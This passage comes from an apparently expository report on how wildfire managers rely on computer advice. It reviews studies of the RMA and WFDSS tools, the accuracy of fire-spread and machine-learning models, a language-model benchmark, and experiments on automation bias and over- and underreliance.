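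Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, extended the research to incident management teams and local fire staff. They collected 94 survey responses covering 69 fires from the 2021 season, more than half of the fires that used RMA that year. They also interviewed 14 people about two fires in 2022, Bear Trap in New Mexico and Cedar Creek in Oregon. Eight of them were members of incident management teams, and only two were agency administrators.

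Most survey respondents found the tools accurate, relevant and easy to interpret. They most often reported using them for operations and long-term assessment, for setting objectives and strategy, and for comparing courses of action. Just over half had used them to frame a WFDSS decision. These answers suggest that some people consult the maps while the choice is still open, a practice the line officers seldom described. But a respondent who used a map only to confirm a course of action they already preferred could still truthfully report using it to compare options.

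Interviewees also found the maps particularly useful for justifying an indirect line, which crews build some distance from the fire, to people who wanted a direct attack. The interviewees might have been using the maps to cover for a decision already made or to explain a sound one well.

Whether a team used the maps depended heavily on its senior members. One interviewee said that if the incident commander, operations chief and safety officer were sceptical, the team wouldn't use the maps. Others said that people under stress go back to the methods and colleagues they know. An incident commander thought most teams needed an RMA expert on hand, because many members manage fires on top of a day job that doesn't involve these tools. The dashboard reaches far more fires than the travelling teams did, but it doesn't provide a colleague to go through the map with the administrator and question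 it.

### When local people disagree with the map

Some disagreement with the maps is justified. The widely used maps of suppression difficulty and control locations are based on fixed fire conditions and don't change with the forecast. If the weather turns cool and damp, they may still mark an area as difficult when crews could work there. An interviewee told Beeton and colleagues that teams had succeeded in places where the maps indicated they couldn't, probably because of a change in weather or season. A line officer in the earlier study complained that RMA's evacuation data didn't match conditions on the ground.

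In cases like these, local knowledge corrects the advice, and following the map would be overreliance. But people can also appeal to local knowledge when the map is right. An agency administrator told Beeton and colleagues that when the maps indicate a big box around a fire, people tend to throw them out and rely on local experience. The administrator said the result is another line that the fire burns over or that nobody ever uses, which, if true, is underreliance. Neither study counted how often the local people were right.

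Fire managers tend to see only part of the evidence on whether these tools are accurate. Respondents in Beeton and colleagues' study said they trusted the tools more after seeing a fire's final boundary match the maps. Such a match is weak evidence of accuracy, because crews use the maps to decide where to build firelines, so a fire may stop at a mapped location partly because crews worked there. If a crew stays out of an area because the map rates it as too difficult, it will never find out whether it could have stopped the fire there.

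### Fear of blame

A line officer told Schultz and colleagues that if a firefighter gets hurt while trying to put a fire out, people accept it as part of the job. But if the officer had pulled crews back to a ridge and somebody got hurt there, the officer said, "that's my fault because I chose to do this other action". The officer also said it was much easier to tell the community that crews had done everything they could. A few officers also thought they would have less access to crews and equipment if they chose an indirect approach, particularly if it went badly.

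Some of Fillmore and Paveglio's interviewees also worried that if a fire ended badly, investigators could trace the outcome to a manager who had overridden WFDSS. One administrator had seen colleagues get "really stressed out" about justifying a departure from the software's output, but didn't share the feeling.

Fear of criticism can cause underreliance or overreliance, depending on the advice. If a map correctly shows that a direct attack is dangerous and unlikely to work, an administrator who attacks anyway to avoid criticism is underrelying on it. If WFDSS recommends a larger team than the fire needs, an administrator who orders it only because refusing would look bad later is overrelying on the advice. In both cases the administrator picks the option that will be easier to defend and may already have a good idea of how accurate the advice is, so better training in the models wouldn't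 fix the problem. The 2026 presumption of full suppression probably makes an indirect approach even harder to defend.

### Why interviews miss overreliance

These studies suggest that fire managers rely on computer advice too little, if they rely on it at all, but interviews are much better at finding underreliance than overreliance. A manager can remember ignoring a map, and an analyst can complain that nobody listened, but someone who unknowingly followed bad advice has nothing to report. At Las Dispensas, staff treated 18 people as "the required numbers" without knowing that nobody had made the computer runs cited to support that figure. If an interviewer had asked them the day before the burn whether they relied too much on models, they could honestly have said no.

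The trust people say they have in a forecast may also be a poor guide to whether they act on it. Participants in Toman and colleagues' project had less confidence in forecasts of wind and rain than in those of humidity. People on the Las Dispensas burn were also sceptical of wind forecasts, but the crew relied on one when it decided to go ahead.

Another problem is that Schultz and colleagues' interviewees had trouble recalling details of fires more than a year old, and most were describing fires from one or two years earlier. Hindsight bias could make this worse. A line officer who knows what the analysis showed and how the fire ended may underestimate how unsure they were beforehand and remember the advice as confirming a decision they had already made.

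In the two WFDSS studies, only about four in ten of the eligible people the researchers approached gave an interview. Beeton and colleagues could not calculate a response rate, because nobody has a record of everyone who used RMA, and they think their respondents were probably early adopters. They also designed the survey with RMA's leaders, and the Forest Service's fire branch paid for the study. The office that runs WFDSS funded Noble's work, but this is less of a worry because the findings were unflattering. All the interviews and the survey predate the current version of WFDSS, which can display some of RMA's maps and may have addressed some of the complaints.

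Still, researchers heard about decisions being made before the analysis from people in the Northwest and the Southwest and from line officers who received RMA. That is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it does not show how common the practice is or whether it leads to worse decisions. The 2026 review by Rapp and colleagues covered 27 papers, mostly about the United States, and concluded that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether these tools improve decisions. It included only studies based on interviews, focus groups or open-ended survey answers, so it would have missed an analysis of decision logs.

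### What a log of decisions would show

To measure reliance, a researcher needs to know how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose two managers each receive 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice followed | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All advice followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

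Both managers could tell an interviewer that they usually follow the advice but use their own judgement. Manager A catches 16 of the 20 errors and rejects only four sound recommendations. Manager B follows 80 percent of the advice whether it is right or wrong, so B's overrides are no better than chance.

Even this table doesn't show whether managers followed the advice or already agreed with it. A manager who never opened the software might have chosen the recommended option 80 times out of 100. So a useful log would record what the manager planned to do before seeing the advice. It would also include the advice as it first appeared, the inputs and software version, the final decision and the reasons for it, what crews actually did, and how the fire behaved.

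If FSPro gives a 20 percent chance that a fire will reach a town and the fire doesn't get there, that doesn't make the forecast wrong. To judge the advice, an analyst would have to collect many such forecasts and check whether the fire reached the town in about a fifth of them. Suppression also affects the outcome, so the log would have to include what crews did to stop the fire.

No agency is known to publish a log like this. The closest equivalent is the permanent record of decisions in WFDSS. For team size, it includes the recommendation, the manager's choice and any reason for departing from the recommendation. A researcher could compare these with what happened next, such as whether the manager soon had to order a larger team.

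But the comparison would mislead if managers adjusted the ratings until the recommendation matched their plan, because the record would then show them following advice they had rejected. An unusually high number of fires scoring 14, just below the score for the largest kind of team, would suggest this, although a fire that really is moderate on every item also scores 14. A saved history of every change to the ratings would be better evidence, but managers who fear being blamed for an override might then work out the adjusted ratings before entering any.

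## How fire models and AI systems score against past fires

Even a perfect log of decisions would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice is right. Researchers estimate this by running a model on past fires and comparing its output with what happened. Fire tools do moderately well on these tests, but their scores tend to be lowest, or missing, for the days when fires destroy towns.

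### Spread equations that run slow

*Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates* (Cruz and Alexander, 2013) reviewed 49 datasets that compare predicted with observed rates of spread. In slightly more than half of them, the average error was between 51 and 75 percent. In three quarters of the datasets, fires tended to spread faster than the models predicted.

Some models have errors of only 20 to 40 percent on the data researchers used to build them. Cruz and Alexander expected larger errors in daily operations, where fuels vary and weather forecasts are uncertain. They traced most error to three causes: using a model where it doesn't apply, inaccuracy in the model, and bad inputs, such as the missing fuel models at Las Dispensas.

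They suggested an error of plus or minus 35 percent, about one standard deviation, as a reasonable standard. By that standard, a prediction of 20 chains per hour means about 13 to 27, and about a third of fires would still fall outside that range.

An error in the predicted rate of spread matters more for evacuation plans than for decisions based on flame length. If a program's prediction is 60 percent too low, the fire moves 2.5 times as fast as predicted and reaches a road or a house in only 40 percent of the time the planner expected. The flames grow by less. If the heat released per unit area is as expected, the flame-length formula given earlier makes them 2.5^0.46, or about 1.5, times as long, so a predicted four-foot flame, at the limit for hand crews, would actually be about six feet long.

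Fire models are particularly weak at predicting crown fires, which spread through the treetops. Alexander and Cruz report that the modelling systems agencies in western North America commonly use tend to underpredict these fires. They add that some researchers have tended to avoid evaluating their models at all because good field data are so hard to collect.

The 2013 review is old, but agencies still use the same basic equation. *Wildfire Management* (Howard, 2025), the GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that much of the later work with machine learning has gone into the equation's inputs, such as vegetation maps. In one case, combining satellite images with ground surveys improved the accuracy of a wildfire model's estimates by 38 percent. Better maps should reduce input errors but can't remove a bias in the equation itself.

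Cruz and Alexander also found that models combining solid field observations with well-accepted equations predicted fire spread adequately far outside the conditions in their original data. Machine-learning models often can't do this, because nothing in their structure determines how a fire should respond to a wind stronger than any in the training data.

### Learning where fires stop

The Potential Control Location maps on the Risk Management Assistance dashboard developed from a study of 238 large fires in southern Idaho and northern Nevada. In *An empirical machine learning method for predicting potential fire control locations*, O'Connor, Calkin and Thompson (2017) used boosted logistic regression to relate the final edges of those fires to terrain, fuel, roads and suppression effort. Boosting adds together many simple models, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones.

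The model classified final fire edges with 69 percent accuracy on separate test data. How good that is depends on the share of test locations that were on a fire's edge. If half were, a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time.

The model didn't use the weather during each fire. O'Connor and colleagues reasoned that terrain and fuel strongly affect how fires spread under "all but the most extreme fire weather conditions". That is a sensible basis for a preseason planning map, but it doesn't cover days of the most extreme weather, when a manager most needs to know whether a ridge will stop a fire.

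*Modelling Potential Control Locations* (O'Connor, Haas and colleagues, 2022) reports that analysts had applied the method to more than 200 large western wildfires by 2022. Howard describes a Colorado fire that year for which the map indicated that crews had a better chance of control on the western side, and they planned their response accordingly. This example doesn't show how the crews would have fared with a different plan.

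In a later test covering the 2021 to 2024 fire seasons, the maps classified 60 to 85 percent of control features correctly, depending on how severe the burning conditions were, according to the US Forest Service's *FireCon*. The low end evidently comes from severe conditions, because the agency built FireCon to improve on it by accounting for more extreme weather and fuel. A manager who had checked the map on a dozen mild days could reasonably expect it to be right 85 percent of the time, then rely on it on a severe day when its accuracy was closer to 60 percent.

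FireCon, short for Daily Fire Containment Suitability, is a neural network that the Forest Service developed with Microsoft. It builds on the Potential Control Location maps, which analysts update once a year, by adding current and forecast weather and changing fuel conditions. Each day it produces one map showing how likely crews are to contain a fire at each location and another showing whether that likelihood is rising or falling. Researchers and managers piloted it in the western states in the 2026 season, and the agency also tested a 48-hour forecast.

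The agency says initial results suggest that classification accuracy rose by at least 10 percent across places of low, moderate and high suitability. It doesn't say how many fires this covers, or whether a 10 percent gain on a score of 60 means 66 or 70. More importantly, suitability describes the place, so a gain in every suitability class could still come mostly from mild days. The figure therefore doesn't show whether FireCon has fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

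The US Forest Service also warns that FireCon doesn't account for public or firefighter safety. A line could therefore be very likely to hold and still be too dangerous to send a crew to.

In related work, researchers are trying to predict further ahead. The US Forest Service's *Seven days ahead* (2026) describes work by the researcher Jesse Young and managers of Washington State's Okanogan–Wenatchee National Forest to map where firelines may hold. Their work starts from the observation that a line's chance of holding changes substantially with wind, humidity and vegetation.

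A fire in the same forest provides evidence for this. In *Containment lines, PODs and suppression success*, Young, O'Connor and colleagues studied the Schneider Springs Fire, which burned about 46,000 hectares in 2021. They used twice-daily satellite detections to reconstruct where the fire stopped and where it kept going. Crews had less success when the air was dry and the wind strong. Gaps in the tree canopy helped them, but less when it was windy.

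Firelines that crews built or prepared during the fire made a large difference. The value of lines that planners identified in advance depended on the circumstances. Planners choose those lines for weather at the 90th percentile, so about one day in ten has worse weather than the lines are meant for.

Young and colleagues used 24-hour averages of wind and dryness, partly because they thought hourly data might add noise. But a daily average can hide two hours of very strong wind, which may be long enough for a fire to cross a control line. They recommend that future studies use finer weather data.

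### Dividing crews among many fires

In a busy season, fire managers must also decide which fires get crews. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) tested the crew-allocation system mentioned earlier. The system predicts how many acres each fire will grow by the next day with a given number of crews, then searches for the best crew assignments over 14 days, allowing for travel and rest.

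The prediction is difficult because dispatchers send more crews to more dangerous fires. When the researchers ran an ordinary regression on past fires, it indicated that extra crews made fires grow. They dealt with this through a method called double machine learning. One model predicts a fire's growth from its weather, terrain, fuel and recent behaviour, and another predicts from the same information how many crews dispatchers would normally have sent. A third model then estimates how departures from the normal number of crews relate to departures from the expected growth:

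predicted growth with *x* crews = expected growth + *f*(*x* − expected crews)

The function *f* also depends on the fire's conditions. The researchers constrained it so that extra crews could never increase predicted growth. This constraint is reasonable, but it partly builds the assumption that crews help into the model. The researchers acknowledge that dispatchers may have acted on information missing from the data, which would still bias the estimate.

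Boussioux and colleagues trained the models on fires from 2015 to 2022 and tested them on fires from 2023 and 2024. The final prediction explained about 29 percent of the variation in fires' daily growth. Including the previous day's growth improved the forecasts more than adding detailed weather, vegetation or satellite data did.

They then compared the optimiser with four simple rules for sending out crews. The table gives the predicted acres saved each summer, relative to sending no crews, when crews stay within their own region.

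| How crews are assigned | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42,569 (1.2%) | 52,709 (0.6%) |
| Largest fires first | 51,894 (1.5%) | 55,011 (0.6%) |
| Nearest fires first | 64,572 (1.9%) | 87,486 (1.0%) |
| Greatest predicted benefit by the next day | 71,620 (2.1%) | 98,515 (1.1%) |
| Optimiser | 148,185 (4.3%) | 183,924 (2.1%) |

The optimiser saved about twice as many acres as the best simple rule, but these savings were estimated by the learned model of fire growth, not measured on real fires. The same model guides the optimiser and scores its choices, which probably inflates the estimate. Suppose a crew would save 100 acres on either of two fires, but the model wrongly predicts 60 acres for the first and 140 for the second. The optimiser sends the crew to the second fire and is credited with 140 acres. The simple rule based on predicted benefit also gains from such errors, but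 it looks only one day ahead, while the optimiser can exploit them over two weeks.

None of the rules reproduces what dispatchers did. Dispatchers seem to have responded mainly to a fire's size and the weather, and they could also see things the rules leave out, such as a town in the fire's path. The optimiser's target is acres, which the researchers use as a proxy for damage.

The test also leaves out the days when fires grew fastest. Boussioux and colleagues removed days on which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, roughly the top 15 percent, from both the training and test data, partly because some were probably reporting errors. They say the result is not "a model of tail fire behavior". This may be a good choice for routine dispatching, but a coordinator using the system during a bad week would be relying on it for the kind of day that was removed.

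### Language models on five wildfire tasks

In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 language models on five wildfire tasks, though 19 handled only text and could not do every task. The main comparison covers six models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, and two whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick.

Each model did each task twice. In the "bare" run it received only the question and its basic data. In the "grounded" run it also received something that might help, such as a database tool or records of similar fires. The table shows the range of scores for the six main models, and how a simple method that uses no language model scored.

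| Task and measure | Added when grounded | Simple method | Bare | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict tomorrow's staffing on a fire (error, lower is better) | Up to six similar days from earlier fires | Repeat today's number: 0.146 | 0.157–0.193 | 0.170–0.248 |
| Spot smoke in camera images (share of smoky images found) | An earlier, clear image from the same camera | Detect changes between images: 0.920 | 0.509–0.643 | 0.554–0.741 |
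| Answer questions about aerial images (accuracy) | A summary of temperature readings | Most common answer: 0.627 | 0.534–0.650 | 0.544–0.657 |
| Forecast fire danger around the Mediterranean (ranking score, higher is better) | Typical conditions for the month | Rank by temperature: 0.654 | 0.485–0.697 | 0.515–0.682 |
| Answer questions about 2.3 million fire records (accuracy) | A tool for searching the database | Always give the same answer: 0.141 | 0.000–0.160 | 0.885–1.000 |

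The models were much more accurate when they could look up the answer with the database tool. The four proprietary models then got almost every question right. The other two did nearly as well, and most of their errors came from guessing the wrong date format.

Extra context was much less useful when the models had to make a forecast from it. No model predicted staffing better than repeating today's number, and the records of similar fires made five of the six worse. One of the downloadable models mostly copied the median of its examples in 284 of 300 forecasts, and the other did so in 259. An incident commander who saw such a forecast beside a list of comparable fires might think the model had compared them carefully. The models did better when Zhao and colleagues chose examples that also matched recent changes in staffing and fire growth, but still not clearly better than with no examples.

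The fire-danger task also tested calibration, as described earlier for FSPro's forecasts. The models' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 12 to 33 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for a forecast based only on the month. This was partly because Zhao and colleagues had not told the models that fires occurred in 34 percent of the sample, far more often than in real life. Once they did, the proprietary models' gap shrank to between 2.5 and 15 points. A manager in the field would also have to supply a realistic base rate, which nobody knows well for the rarest events.

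The smoke results show that benchmark scores can mislead. The earlier image was usually much older for smoky scenes than for clear ones, so more had changed in the meantime. This helped the simple change detector score higher than every model at finding smoke, though it also raised false alarms on 43 percent of clear images. When Zhao and colleagues matched the time gaps, the detector's overall accuracy fell to 54 percent, close to chance and below every model's.

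Labels can also be wrong. In the aerial dataset, the recorded temperatures for 67 images of fires went no higher than about 187°C. This is below the 200°C threshold for a fire, so the labels describe the scenes as smouldering or free of fire. In the grounded run, images like these accounted for 15 of the models' 34 errors on the questions that depended most directly on temperature, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

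Zhao and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and didn't turn on extra reasoning, so better prompting might well raise the scores. A conventional classifier trained on the fire-danger data scored 0.851, well above every language model. On this evidence, an agency would do better to have a language model find records and run specialised forecasting tools than to ask it for a forecast.

### How 95 percent accuracy can miss the worst days

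Suppose a model forecasts whether a fire will blow up (suddenly start to grow far faster) the next day. An agency tests it on 1,000 past days, 40 of which had blow-ups (these numbers are invented).

| | Blow-up happened | Ordinary day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model forecast a blow-up | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Model forecast an ordinary day | 32 | 942 | 974 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The model is right on 950 of the 1,000 days, which makes it 95 percent accurate, but it misses 32 of the 40 blow-up days, or 80 percent. A forecaster who said "ordinary day" every time would be 96 percent accurate and would miss every blow-up.

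Suppose another model catches 32 of the 40 blow-ups but raises 70 false alarms. Its 78 errors lower its accuracy to 92.2 percent. Compared with the first model, it misses 24 fewer blow-ups but raises 52 more false alarms. It is the better model if a missed blow-up does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm, and near a town the ratio is surely far higher.

Something similar happens when a model predicts an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose its forecasts are right on average, so that fires grow by an average of 1,000 acres on the days when it predicts 1,000. If *R*² is the share of the variation that the model explains, its average forecast for days on which fires actually grew by *y* acres is roughly

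mean growth + *R*² × (*y* − mean growth)

In Boussioux and colleagues' data the mean growth was 683 acres a day, and *R*² was about 0.29. For days on which a fire grew by 3,000 acres, the average forecast would therefore be about

683 + 0.29 × (3,000 − 683) ≈ 1,355 acres

This is less than half of what happened, even though the forecasts have no overall bias. The available data can't distinguish the 3,000-acre days well enough in advance, so the forecasts stay closer to the mean. An inquiry that looked only at the worst days would find the model's forecasts far too low on most of them.

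Data on extreme fires is scarce, which is why Howard warned Congress that AI may be less useful for predicting the most extreme wildfires. GAO also notes that machine learning can generate plausible synthetic data to fill some gaps. But synthetic extreme fires would reflect what the modellers already believe about them, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that a system would do well on real ones.

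Climate change adds to the problem because it makes past fires a poorer guide to future ones. Boussioux and colleagues tested their model on later years than they trained it on, which is a better check than mixing all the years together. However, their model combines decision trees, which in effect average the outcomes of similar past cases. After training on days with at most 4,000 acres of growth, it can hardly predict a 20,000-acre day, however extreme the weather.

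Past firefighting also affects the data, because a fire's final edge depends on what crews did as well as on the land. At Schneider Springs, cooler and damper weather in mid-September helped crews strengthen their lines. A line that held that week might have failed in August, but a model trained only on final edges, without weather data, would rate it as a good place to stop a fire.

Better records can fix part of this problem. *Enhancing Wildfire Response Through Fireline Effectiveness Analysis* (Arkowitz) describes a national dataset of more than 1,150 large fires. It sorts firelines into those that held, those that burned over and those the fire never reached, so researchers can avoid counting an untested line as a success. Places where crews built no line are still untested.

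### Would people have done better?

People have seen few extreme fires too, so GAO's warning also applies to them. A model that predicts only 8 of 40 blow-ups is still useful if an experienced manager would have predicted five, or 15 different ones. Whether to rely on the model depends on how well the manager does with it compared with working alone on the same days.

*A promising future for fire weather forecasting using AI* (Barosh, 2025) describes a neural network that the researcher Ryan Lagerquist developed to correct the forecasts of the National Weather Service's main global model. The network predicts seven measures of fire danger up to 14 days ahead. It was more accurate than the original model in 41 of 42 comparisons for fast-changing measures, such as how quickly a new fire could spread, and in 31 of 42 for slow-changing ones, such as drought.

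The network also forecasts a range of outcomes instead of just one. Two days before the Marshall Fire in Colorado in December 2021, both its median and its worst-case forecast put the area in the most extreme category of fire danger. This is promising because managers need to know the worst case when deciding whether to bring in more crews. But the same category covered much of the southern Rocky Mountains that day, and we can't tell from one famous fire how often such a forecast is followed by an ordinary day. The network was also compared with another computer model, not with a person.

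Official outlooks are closer to a human benchmark, though the forecasters who issue them also use models. Riley, Stonesifer and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing predictive services' 7-day fire potential outlook*, tested the outlooks that US fire agencies receive. They found "some skill" at predicting ignitions, escaped fires and large fires in the Northwest and Southwest. The outlooks might not be hard for a new model to beat, but someone would have to test both on the same days to find out.

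None of the AI studies here compares its system with human experts. Zhao and colleagues had no experts do their tasks, and Boussioux and colleagues compared their optimiser with simple rules. Experienced managers may well be better than the models at noticing an unusual local wind, and worse at keeping track of forty fires at once. To learn which of these advantages matters more on the worst days, researchers would need to ask managers for their own forecasts before showing them the model's.

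Managers have to choose among dozens of forecasting products whose reliability in operation nobody has independently evaluated, according to HES Lab's *Inventory and Evaluation of Operational Fire Potential Forecasts Across Scales*. In earlier interviews, managers said they felt overwhelmed and didn't know which products to trust. The project, which runs from 2026 to 2029, will catalogue the products and test some of them, with separate results for different fire regimes, seasons and scales. It would be more useful if it also reported results for the most extreme days separately, because a product that ranks first over a whole season might not rank first on those days.

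## Experiments on how people rely on advice that is usually right

Fire researchers have rarely asked managers for their own forecasts before showing them a model's, but psychologists use this method routinely. A participant answers a question alone, sees a computer's advice and answers again. The researcher knows the right answer, so they can tell when the advice helped and when it misled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and 20 of them used this method.

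### Counting both kinds of mistake

In an invented example, burn planners judge whether the flames will stay below four feet in each of 200 planned burns. A program also judges each burn and is right in 180 cases.

| Program's advice | Planner's first answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 24 | 16 |
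| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The advice raised the planners' score from 150 right answers to 168. They switched in 24 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the program was right, a rate of 60 percent, which researchers call relative AI reliance. They kept their own answer in 4 of the 10 cases where they were right and the program was wrong, so their relative self-reliance was 40 percent.

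An older measure counts final answers that match wrong advice. By that measure, the planners followed wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases, but in ten of those they had already made the same mistake, so the program misled them in only six.

A planner who copied the program every time would have scored 180, which beats 168. Whether copying is a good policy depends on which 20 burns the program gets wrong, because the score counts a flare-up on a remote ridge the same as one beside a town.

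### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that announced events on the gauges and was right nearly every time. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges missed about 3 percent of the same events. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the aid and the students knew that the gauges were always right.

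*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak automation bias from strong. In the weak form, people follow a system without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Something like each happened at the Las Dispensas burn. Staff accepted a minimum of 18 people without looking for the computer runs behind it, and the crew kept to a plan based on a northwest wind while smoke drifted on a southwest one.

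Other experiments tested how well people notice when a machine fails. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it kept changing. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people detected fewer failures as a system became more reliable.

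Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, mostly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent them.

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling this complacency. Someone who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, even though they will miss some failures. To show that people check too little, a researcher has to work out how often they should check. That depends on how much harm a missed failure would do as well as on how often failures happen, so a checking rate that suits a photocopier could be far too low for a burn plan.

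### Does an AI label make people more credulous?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out that the exercise deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own marks.

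When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points under the colleague's label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent, compared with about 14 percent in the raw averages. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers' ratings of the AI's ability seemed to account for much of the effect on work that deserved an 8, but the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks.

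The wrong mark itself seems to have mattered more than its label. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers who had the checklist still left around half of that error in place when the mark was too harsh, and more when it was too lenient. Lenient errors are more worrying for fire, because lenient advice predicts too little of it. Some of the remaining gap could be ordinary disagreement about marking, since all four groups were given a suggested mark. The experiment also can't detect underreliance, because the suggested mark was always wrong.

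Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people. The guidance was right for 40 faces and wrong for the other 40. People with AI guidance agreed with it on an average of 30.5 faces where it was right and 17.9 where it was wrong. The averages for human guidance were 30.2 and 16.7, too close to the AI figures to count as different.

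Participants agreed with wrong guidance on 45 percent of faces, but much of that agreement was probably coincidence. In an earlier study, people without guidance classified about 67 percent of such faces correctly. At that rate, participants would agree with right guidance on about 27 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on about 13 of 40, even without seeing the guidance. The AI guidance therefore changed only about four answers for the better and five for the worse, which fits the overall accuracy of 66 percent.

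Participants were also poor at describing their own reliance. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces. Most definitions treat overreliance as unintentional, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), so it is unsurprising that fire managers rarely mentioned overreliance in interviews.

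### Clinicians who trusted themselves too much

Some recent experiments with professionals found more underreliance than overreliance. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues reanalysed four medical studies covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians diagnosed each case, saw the AI's advice and diagnosed it again.

The analysis compares each mistake with the matching correct response as an odds ratio. For automation bias, the mistake is giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and the correct response is keeping the right answer. In the invented table above, these happened 6 and 4 times in 200 cases, so

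automation bias = (6 ÷ 194) ÷ (4 ÷ 196) ≈ 1.5

For "self-anchoring bias", the mistake is sticking to a wrong answer despite right advice:

self-anchoring bias = (16 ÷ 184) ÷ (24 ÷ 176) ≈ 0.64

A value above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. The clinicians' results were:

| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
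| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All four | – | – | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Overall, clinicians resisted wrong advice about five times as often as they were misled by it, but they rejected useful advice about twice as often as they accepted it. The combined figures mostly reflect the endoscopy study, which was far larger than the others. The MRI radiologists had some reason to stick with their own judgments, since they were right 79 percent of the time unaided and the AI was hardly better. The ECG group scored only 56 percent unaided and changed their minds much more readily.

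Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

A burn boss can easily make the same mistake. Suppose they start with even odds that the flames will stay low, and the humidity forecast raises the odds to 4 to 1. A program also gives 4 to 1. If these were independent evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the program used the same humidity forecast, its answer adds nothing, and the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A person can therefore give the program too little weight when it disagrees with them and too much when it agrees.

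### Who answers first

The results are bleaker in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, about a third of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The least experienced were about 80 percent accurate when the suggestion was right and 20 percent accurate when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

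The review included only studies of automation bias or overreliance, so it can't show how common the problem is compared with underreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites another systematic review that found underreliance more common. In the paper's own experiment, people answering questions with a computer's help missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit and were misled on 1.7 percent.

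Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view probably explains part of the disagreement. Two of the studies that Romeo and Conti describe found that people were more easily misled when they saw the advice first. In another, people who had to answer first followed less of the wrong advice. But answering first can also make people cling to their first answer, as many of the clinicians did.

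Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, tested the timing of advice from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, some saw the advice only after giving an answer that contradicted it. They followed it less than people who saw it from the start, rejecting more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

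This is a problem for the standard method, because asking people for a first answer probably reduces the overreliance the researcher wants to measure. It also helps explain the fire evidence. Managers who agree on a strategy before opening WFDSS have in effect answered first, and they mostly ignore what the software adds. By contrast, the staff at Las Dispensas saw the figure of 18 people before anyone had worked out their own.

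### When the failure is rare

An AI that is right 92.5 percent of the time is still wrong about once in every 13 cases. The best evidence on much rarer events comes from experiments without AI.

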